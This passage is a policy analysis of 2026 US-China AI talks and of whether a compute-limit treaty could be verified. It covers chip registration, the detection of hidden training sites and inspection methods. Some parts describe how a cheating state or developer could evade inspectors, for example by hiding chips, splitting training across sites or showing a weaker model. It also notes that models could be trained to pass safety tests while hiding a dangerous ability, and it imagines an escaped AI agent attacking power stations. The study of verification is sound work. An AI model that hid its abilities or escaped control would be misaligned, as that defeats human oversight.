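Bessent led the preparations for the September talks. Stan reported that his team proposed a system for each country to alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) later reported that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump has also said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to Berkowitz.

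Xi asked for safeguards and the American president was reluctant, the reverse of the roles hawks usually describe. Xi's request is weak evidence of what China would accept, because he gives up nothing by calling for human control, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the one ahead. A general call for safeguards also does not show that Xi would let foreigners inspect Chinese data centers. But the United States could learn a good deal by proposing a specific limit with specific inspections, since a Chinese refusal would support the hawks and an acceptance would remove their main objection.

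The two governments settled for the regular dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would call for using the channel or what each country would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

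Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dialogue in which each country would explain how it identifies and reduces particular risks. This would be much less than a negotiation, since it might lead to mutual understandings but not formal commitments. Such talks could still prepare for an arms limit. For example, before two countries can agree to stop when AI reaches a dangerous ability, they need tests that both accept as a measure of that ability.

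In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly in public and briefly hugged, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The main result on AI was their pledge to keep humans involved in its military uses.

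In an interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described the pledge in two ways. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to approve every target that an armed drone selected, while under the second a general could order an attack and leave the drones to choose their own targets. Nuclear launches would fall under both versions, but much of what armed forces want from AI would fall only under the first.

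The pledge's legal weight is also uncertain. Biden and Xi's 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement, as Brookings points out.

### How the administration justified the talks

In his November 10 speech, Bessent argued that the dialogue with Beijing would guard against risks that both countries share and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, but he thought they could compete for supremacy and cooperate on risk at the same time.

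This argument is persuasive for the incident channel. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese power stations, Beijing might take the attack for an act of war, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The United States would want to send that warning even if it cared only about its own safety. The argument is much weaker for a cap or a pause, which would require both countries to give up something they are competing for.

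Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was more concerned about where the talks might lead, writing on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. The administration has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan.

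Kratsios's objection is harder to satisfy than a worry about cheating, which China could in theory answer by opening its data centers. If he objects to international control itself, more evidence of compliance won't help, and he might object to the inspectors who supplied it too. An international body set up to adjudicate a pause would come close to what he rejects. A treaty between just two countries, with inspectors drawn from their own governments, might avoid the objection, since the United States would not be submitting to anyone else's rules. He has not said whether he would accept one.

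The results of the talks fit Banks's advice fairly well, though this does not show that his letter influenced them. The incident channel passes his test easily. The pledge on military decisions passes if American commanders would insist on human involvement anyway, as they surely would for nuclear weapons. The pledge is doubtful for fast drone battles, where an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not.

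Banks's standard is whether a policy is worth adopting unilaterally, so it gives little guidance on what the United States should reveal in an exchange of testing methods with China. Testing its own models is in America's interest, but explaining the tests to China is a separate decision with its own risks. Chinese developers could use the information to make their models safer, or to train them to pass the tests while hiding a dangerous ability.

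### The response in Congress

*Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi* (Reed, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned what Xi's visit to Washington had achieved. They might have thought that Trump had failed to win any real limit on AI, or that he had been too friendly to a rival. Their dissatisfaction with the summit is therefore weak evidence of how Congress would receive a stronger agreement.

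James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat in the House, argued in early November that the AI dialogue with China should continue under the next Congress. He said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" or their water authorities any more than Americans do, according to *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026). His argument assumes only that the Chinese government wants to protect itself, not that it can be trusted. The argument is stronger for accidents, which harm the country that causes them, than for deliberate hacking, which either government might want to keep doing.

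Two senior House Republicans raised a different worry that month, warning that China's growing dominance in AI threatened American economic security. They urged Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They are concerned about whose models businesses around the world adopt. A pause in frontier training would not settle that contest, because Chinese companies could keep selling cheap models they had already trained. A hawk who cares mainly about market share might therefore want terms such as limits on subsidies or guaranteed market access for both countries, while one who fears a sudden military advantage might want different terms.

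Congress can also influence any later talks through domestic law. By December 2026 members had proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Any safeguard Congress imposed on American companies for the country's own security would pass Banks's test, so even he should accept the United States asking China to match it. American negotiators would also be asking for something their own companies already did. But China would gain less by agreeing, because the United States would keep the safeguard either way.

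Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The five questions

Banks's test is precise in that an official can apply it to a proposal without knowing China's intentions. For the same reason, China cannot satisfy it through good behavior, which is also true of Aschenbrenner's condition, and the test would rule out a mutual pause at any stage. In their letter, the Democratic senators ask more of China and give it a way to respond, but they leave negotiators to set the standard of proof.

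| Question | Banks's test (May 2026) | The 17 senators' letter (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | A policy must benefit the United States even if it acts alone and China cheats | The United States and China negotiate a formal agreement on advanced AI, and consider a mutual pause |
| What evidence would show it? | An American assessment of the policy; no evidence from China would be needed | Technical verification, with no method or standard of certainty named |
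| Who decides? | Presumably the administration | The two governments would negotiate the terms; the senators named no adjudicator |
| By when? | No date for talks, though he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days | Talks should begin at the September 24 summit; no deadline for an agreement |
| What would the speakers then do? | Banks would support talking to China about "reciprocal action" | They already support an agreement, but did not promise to vote for particular terms |

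## Whether verification could meet the demand

Amodei's pause, the enforceable halt that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, and the agreement that 17 Democratic senators asked for would all require Americans to check what China was doing. They would need to know where China's AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and whether researchers are making progress by methods that need few chips. Large groups of chips are fairly easy to find. It is harder to tell what the chips are computing, and hardest to tell whether researchers have found a method that needs few of them.

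### A draft with numbers in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes treaty articles to address these problems. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

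A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had built 50 to 100 models above the main limit. They had released many of these for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall those.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit.

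To make the limits enforceable, governments would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or their equivalent, at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

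A technical body would run the system under an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Anthropic left open who would adjudicate a pause. Under this draft, the two rivals would do it jointly, so deadlock is a real possibility. The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that one sign of this would be several years of success in solving the problems of keeping AI under control, but they leave the exact conditions open.

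### How small a hidden site would matter

The draft's figures make it possible to work out how big a secret project would have to be. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages, and that the project uses 40 percent of this capacity. Sixteen chips would then need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 chips would need 29 days. (Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic and 50 percent use, which gives two years and 12 days.)

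The table extends the calculation to other sizes and to a limit 100 times higher. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' rough judgment of how hard each site would be to find.

| Hidden chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years | Harder still |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 9.5 months | 79 years | Probably difficult |
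| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to worry about sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. A thousand H100s use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. A large factory could probably power them without a new power line.

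A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to check, because anyone breaking it would need 10,000 chips for most of a year or 100,000 for a month. But it might not restrain much; Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap that slowed the leading laboratories would therefore have to be lower, and verifiers would have to look for smaller sites.

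Passing the limit would not in itself be breakout, because a secret model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would probably be weaker than models already on sale. A site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The honest country would therefore have much longer than 29 days to react, as long as algorithms did not improve.

The limit on further training is more worrying, because a cheater could start from a strong existing model. Sixteen chips would perform 10²³ operations in about six months, and 1,000 chips would do so in less than three days.

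A cheat might also spread its chips over many sites, each too small to register. So far this works poorly, because chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If the frontier is around 10²⁶ operations, that run used about 10²³, a tenth of the draft's main limit.

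### Finding the chips

Chip registration works best if it starts at the factory. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate the supply of memory. Inspectors could compare the number of chips leaving factories with the number data centers declared, then search for any undeclared chips. Manufacturers and distributors already have sales records for the last few years, so this could begin without new technology.

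Sales records are of little use for tracking chips that have left the legal market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 1,000 chips each. China also makes its own AI chips, which inspectors could count at the factory only if Beijing let them in.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering a coded message with a secret key. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the answer from somewhere else, and current chips would need a software update that their owners could decline. Scher and colleagues expect this to work against smugglers and private companies but not against a determined state.

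Satellites are most useful for the largest sites. More than 10,000 chips usually need a big building with its own electrical substation, and they give off enough heat to show up on thermal images. A government might hide them in a plant that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter, so inspectors would have to visit those plants too. Both the satellite monitoring and the inspections are possible now. At around 1,000 chips, satellites become unreliable and monitoring electricity use no longer helps.

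Finding smaller sites would depend on paperwork and informants. Any of the people who deliver the chips, install the cooling or run the machines might report a site. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers money and asylum, and they rate such informants as very useful to foreign inspectors even for a cluster of only 16 chips. Intelligence agencies have long recruited people like this. But informants may not come forward, and the Chinese government could punish those who do.

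### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared data center can count the chips and install tamper-proof cameras. They can also measure power, heat and network traffic, but these give only clues to whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Scher and colleagues do not trust the security of today's chips enough to rely on remote monitoring, so they would start by giving inspectors continuous access. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. This is crude but reliable, and the public would lose some useful services.

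The draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centers, and would rely more on automated checks there. American hawks would probably be most suspicious of such sites in China, but the Pentagon would insist on the same exception for its own.

Devices in the data center could reduce the number of people needed for verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes equipment that would report how much computing a job used and which data and training techniques went into it, without revealing the model.

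Another approach is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips have to send one another enormous updates, whereas a chip answering questions mostly takes in and sends out text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take more than a day. But developers are already learning to train models over slower connections. One group trained a 72-billion-parameter model by compressing its updates about 146-fold and sending them only once every 30 steps. If that method also worked for a trillion parameters, the restriction would slow training only about tenfold.

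*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording all the traffic that enters and leaves the server racks. The operator would commit to these records before knowing which ones inspectors would choose. Inspectors would then pick some at random and repeat the computations on a machine with no outside connection to check that the results match. If they repeated one computation in every thousand, they would almost certainly miss a single false record, but they would have a better than 99 percent chance of catching an operator who had faked 5,000, which is far fewer than it would take to hide a large training run.

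Inspectors who repeat a computation to check it may see a company's model and its customers' conversations. Checking only totals, such as the number of operations in each training run, would be less intrusive, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals reveal too little to rule out covert development. In theory, an operator could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times longer than the original computation. That may be tolerable if inspectors ask for very few proofs.

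Verification equipment is still at an early stage. One idea is to wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that no forbidden model could build up there. When the engineering company Amodo Design tried this, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

Estimates of when such methods could be ready vary. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could check now or soon, including the amount of computing, its location and its division between training and use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, even on pessimistic assumptions, that rules for data centers could be verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that devices able to resist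 a capable state would take two to five years to develop. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, the methods would be ready in time only on the shortest of these estimates.

### Research that needs few chips

Even a perfect count of chips would give less protection as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips five years to train today would take them about 20 months with next year's algorithms and a little over two months with the algorithms available in three years. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think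 anyone should monitor.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Inspectors might have no warning of the next such improvement.

For this reason the draft bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. For medium-sized training runs, they would also check that developers used only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar one would be evidence of forbidden research. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so monitoring researchers is more feasible than it sounds. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers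 might escape notice.

AI may also do some of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not contribute much to creating superintelligence, so their inspectors could concentrate on training. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. If AI can do AI research, models running in a data center that trained nothing might still invent a better algorithm, and inspectors would need to know what people were asking those models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

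### Kokotajlo's alternative

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would let research continue, but slowly and in public. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, the United States and China agree to ban rapid self-improvement by AI, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, as summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), developers would publish their training methods and what happened in their research data centers, but customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the other governments check.

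Kokotajlo worries that a long agreement would make breakout more dangerous, because a country that left could race with 10 or 100 times the computing power it had at the start. Under Plan A, the United States and China would therefore both lose their newer data centers if the deal collapsed. Each might hold a switch that disabled the other's newer data centers, or the United States might build its own in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without starting a world war.

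The plan estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1 percent to the price of each new data center. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure, with 98.5 percent of chips tracked, and says the verification technology would take one or two years to develop.

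The remaining 1 percent would be equivalent to about two million H100s, since the scenario supposes that the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million by early 2029. In one version, a covert project has about 500,000. At 40 percent use, it would pass Scher and colleagues' main limit in less than an hour and a half. That would be disastrous under a halt, because everyone else would have stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects would have about 200 times as many chips and would probably stay ahead. A slowdown can therefore tolerate far more cheating than a halt.

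However, a covert project could read everything the open ones published. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader objected that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make controls on data centers irrelevant. Others replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of this progress depends on many chips. If they are right, the covert project would learn little that it could use.

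Hawks may object to the plan even if the verification works. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the terms that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. That order would fit Senator Banks's test better than starting with a treaty.

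### What a limit should measure

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They instead limit the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance and inspectors can check. However, the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits tied more closely to ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it did not see in training. Laboratories would agree not to pass a given score until they could understand and monitor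 their models well enough.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the losses are equivalent to choosing among 2.7 and 2.1 equally likely fragments, respectively.

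A model's loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. For this reason, a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, considered loss a much better measure than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the comment and calls loss a good candidate for one measure among several.

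Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw several drawbacks to using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare their scores. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. If companies capped only the earlier stage, Kaplan expects they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

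Governments could deal with the first drawback by having inspectors test both countries' models on the same secret text. But a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it was. It could leave material like the test out of its training, or give the inspectors a weaker model and hide the real one. To rule out a second model, inspectors would have to know what the developer's chips had been used for, so a limit on loss would need most of the same verification as a limit on operations.

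The two measures miss different things. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so developers could not avoid its limit by shifting effort there, but it does not account for better algorithms. A sensible treaty might set its binding limit in operations and use loss and tests of ability to decide when to lower it. Independent evaluators would have to run those tests. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentions. Under a treaty with China, some of the evaluators at Anthropic would presumably be Chinese.

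### How much certainty would be enough

Within a few years, inspectors could probably be almost certain about what declared data centers were doing, since they could check as many computations as they liked and switch off any chips they could not account for. These methods would not help them find an undeclared site. Their chances of finding one would depend mostly on how large it was and how long it had to run.

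Suppose that intelligence agencies have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a hidden site with 1,000 chips. They would have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year, but a run there that passed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days would probably finish before they found it. If the limit were 10²⁶ and the site had 10,000 chips, the run would take more than nine months. If the monthly chance of finding this bigger site were 30 percent, the agencies would find it in time in about 97 percent of cases. These monthly chances are invented, and nobody outside the agencies knows the real ones.

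The hawks have not said which of these results would satisfy them. Their stated conditions do not include a minimum probability of detection, a deadline for detection or the smallest violation that inspectors must catch. Setting such thresholds would make little difference for Aschenbrenner or Banks, whose conditions do not depend on the quality of inspections.

Anthropic's statements could support either a strict standard of verification or a fairly relaxed one. The company thinks training runs are easy to conceal, which suggests it would want very strong evidence. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States must stay ahead of China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. If so, a system that could account for nearly all of China's chips should be very useful to the company, even if some research went unobserved.

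A usable standard might require American agencies to have a 90 percent chance of finding any undeclared site with more than 10,000 chips within three months. If Scher and colleagues are right about how visible such sites are, the agencies can probably do this already. They probably could not yet meet the same standard if the threshold were 1,000 chips and the deadline one month. The right deadline would also depend on how far ahead the honest country was.

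One good reason not to name a figure is that nobody has published measurements of how well these methods work together. Governments could start collecting them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The US government could also run an experiment without China, by having one agency hide 1,000 working chips somewhere in the country and timing how long another takes to find them.

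## Whether the conditions can all be met at once

Better inspections would remove only one obstacle to an agreement. Even if inspectors will one day meet any reasonable standard, a critic could still argue that the hawks' conditions conflict with one another and so put off an agreement forever.

The size of the lead is the clearest example. The United States has little reason to accept a limit if it is far ahead and can expect to win, but Aschenbrenner says a treaty would be unstable if the race is close. Hawks call for tighter chip controls when China catches up, and they can say the controls are working and should continue when it falls behind. Verification has a similar problem, because Americans want reliable inspections before they sign. Nobody can fully test inspection methods without access to Chinese data centers, which China has little reason to grant before there is a deal.

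Beijing would also have to limit its AI development while US export controls continued to hold it back. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the United States should coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, he said that American companies should join a verified global pause. The two statements about a pause are compatible if he was ruling out only a pause without China, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably be unsure which one reflects his position.

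Some Chinese officials may distrust the idea of arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing how slowly the Americans and Soviets moved toward cooperating on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that things "did not end well" for the Soviets.

No single hawk sets all of these conditions, so it is unfair to fault any one of them for the combined list. But a president might have to satisfy several kinds of hawk at once to get a treaty through the Senate.

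### Warning time on each side

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the US lead makes a pause difficult. Suppose a country wins once it is 12 months ahead, the United States leads by 6 months, and both countries agree to pause. If China secretly continues, it needs 18 months to win, 6 to catch up and 12 to get far enough ahead. If the United States secretly continues, it needs only 6.

| US lead when the pause begins | Time China needs to win by cheating | Time the US needs to win by cheating |
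|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | None |
| 24 months | 36 months | None |

With a two-year lead, the United States would already have enough of an advantage to win before it signed a pause. Even the best inspections would not protect China, because the United States could use that advantage without breaking the pause.

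For American leads of up to 12 months, Washington's time to notice cheating and Beijing's add up to 24 months. Each extra month of lead gives Washington one more month and Beijing one less, which makes the deal safer for Washington but more dangerous for Beijing.

The model also suggests that China should want the stricter inspections. If a paused laboratory takes two months to restart, Beijing has to detect an American violation within four months, while Washington has 16 months to detect a Chinese one. Hawks have mostly discussed how Americans would check on China. At a six-month lead, letting Chinese inspectors check American laboratories would be more urgent.

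The real times could be very different. If a secret Chinese project had few chips and worked at half speed, it would need 36 months instead of 18. If AI systems were doing research at ten times the old pace, 18 months would shrink to about eight weeks, and 6 months to 18 days.

### How large the lead was in 2026

In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Many American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then on July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* notes that Ryan Fedasiuk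 of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with earlier American models on two indexes that each combine many tests. The results suggested that Kimi K3 had not quite caught up. It trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. scaling01 trusts the Epoch figure more because that index accounts for how hard each test is. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 is strongest in coding.

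These figures measure how long ago American models reached Kimi K3's level. A treaty negotiator would also want to know how long China needs to reach the current American level, which can take longer. scaling01 estimated that the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release, based on their own trends. The estimate based on the trend for China as a whole was 11 months.

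The gap was also wider in hacking, the capability that worries many hawks most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the models tried to turn 41 software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

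Later estimates of the American lead also fell between four and nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's figure for models that anyone can download. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and it scored 162 on Epoch's index. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* pointed out that an American model had first exceeded that score exactly six months earlier. All of these comparisons use released models. American laboratories may be holding back their strongest ones, which would make the true lead longer. Six months is a reasonable working figure for late 2026, but the true lead could be considerably shorter or longer.

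### What chip controls have done to the lead

The history of the controls gives hawks only limited support. An article in Lawfare calls them "a cautionary tale, not a template", because China narrowed the gap during three years of tighter restrictions. Chinese open-weight models also went from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models, though that share reflects price more than ability. China might have caught up completely without the controls, so the narrowing doesn't prove that they failed.

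The controls seem to have had a larger effect on the number of chips each country has. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with nine times the chips can run far more AI researchers and experiments. It can also use more AI in its economy and armed forces.

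A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to preserve this advantage. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing any. The rule requires data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies to have licenses for their advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that if Moonshot completely loses access to rented chips overseas, it expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

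Amodei's response to Kimi K3 partly fits the charge of endless delay. When the US lead seemed to have shrunk, he asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and mandatory testing of capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But the smaller lead did not make him less willing to talk to China, and within months he was also proposing that democracies try to coordinate with it.

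### What the conditions imply at half a year

Aschenbrenner gave two years as an example of a healthy lead. The present US lead is six months, so if he is right that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, the country has a year or two to gain another 18 months. Even the nine-month lead that Ahmed reported as possible would be less than half of Aschenbrenner's example. On Aschenbrenner's terms, Washington should not be offering China a deal now.

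Amodei's figures give the United States a stronger reason to negotiate. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) highlights his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. A six-month lead is too short for that, so either the lead must at least double or China must slow down too.

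Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, thinks the shortfall is much bigger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He may be wrong about the number of years, but his argument still works if safety researchers need only one year.

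A short pause could pass even Senator Banks's test, which is whether a policy would serve America if China cheated. Suppose American laboratories stopped for a month to fix dangerous flaws in their models and China carried on. The American lead would shrink from about six months to about five, and Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of this length would not risk the lead. The pause would pass the test if the repairs were worth more to America than the lost month. A 12-month pause would fail because it would leave the United States about six months behind.

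Neither Anthropic's condition for joining a pause nor the 17 Democratic senators' letter requires a lead of any particular size, and nothing in either conflicts with the present gap. In the model, Beijing would still have some time to discover cheating if America had a six-month lead, so both countries could be safe if inspections were quick enough. With a lead of 12 months or more, even quick inspections could not make both countries safe. Waiting until America is further ahead could therefore make a mutual pause harder to agree on.

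### Whether a lead makes a deal easier

Hawks can reply that a lead produces concessions. Beall's article makes this case for Trump, and Salib would threaten China with throttling for the same reason. The model gives the argument some support. If China expects the American lead to grow, it loses protection every month it waits, so it should want to settle early.

But Aschenbrenner concedes that a government in that position might also attack. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". China's choice between bargaining and attacking would depend heavily on what Washington offered it.

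The most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for accepting inspections is access to chips. In May, Anthropic argued that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage, and Amodei's position on export controls is similar. But if the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may prolong the American lead while giving Beijing no reason to accept inspections.

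An American lead in AI lets Washington tolerate slower detection of violations, which should make hawks easier to satisfy. In the model, American inspectors could take 16 months to discover a Chinese violation and still leave time to respond. A long lead and near-perfect inspections protect against the same danger, so each should reduce how much of the other a hawk needs, though he has reason to want both because the lead might be smaller than it looks.

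### Breaking the verification circle

The United States can begin work on verification without a treaty or China's permission. IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to form a consortium that would build prototypes, offer places to test them, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. Government research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would improve their methods of monitoring foreign compute.

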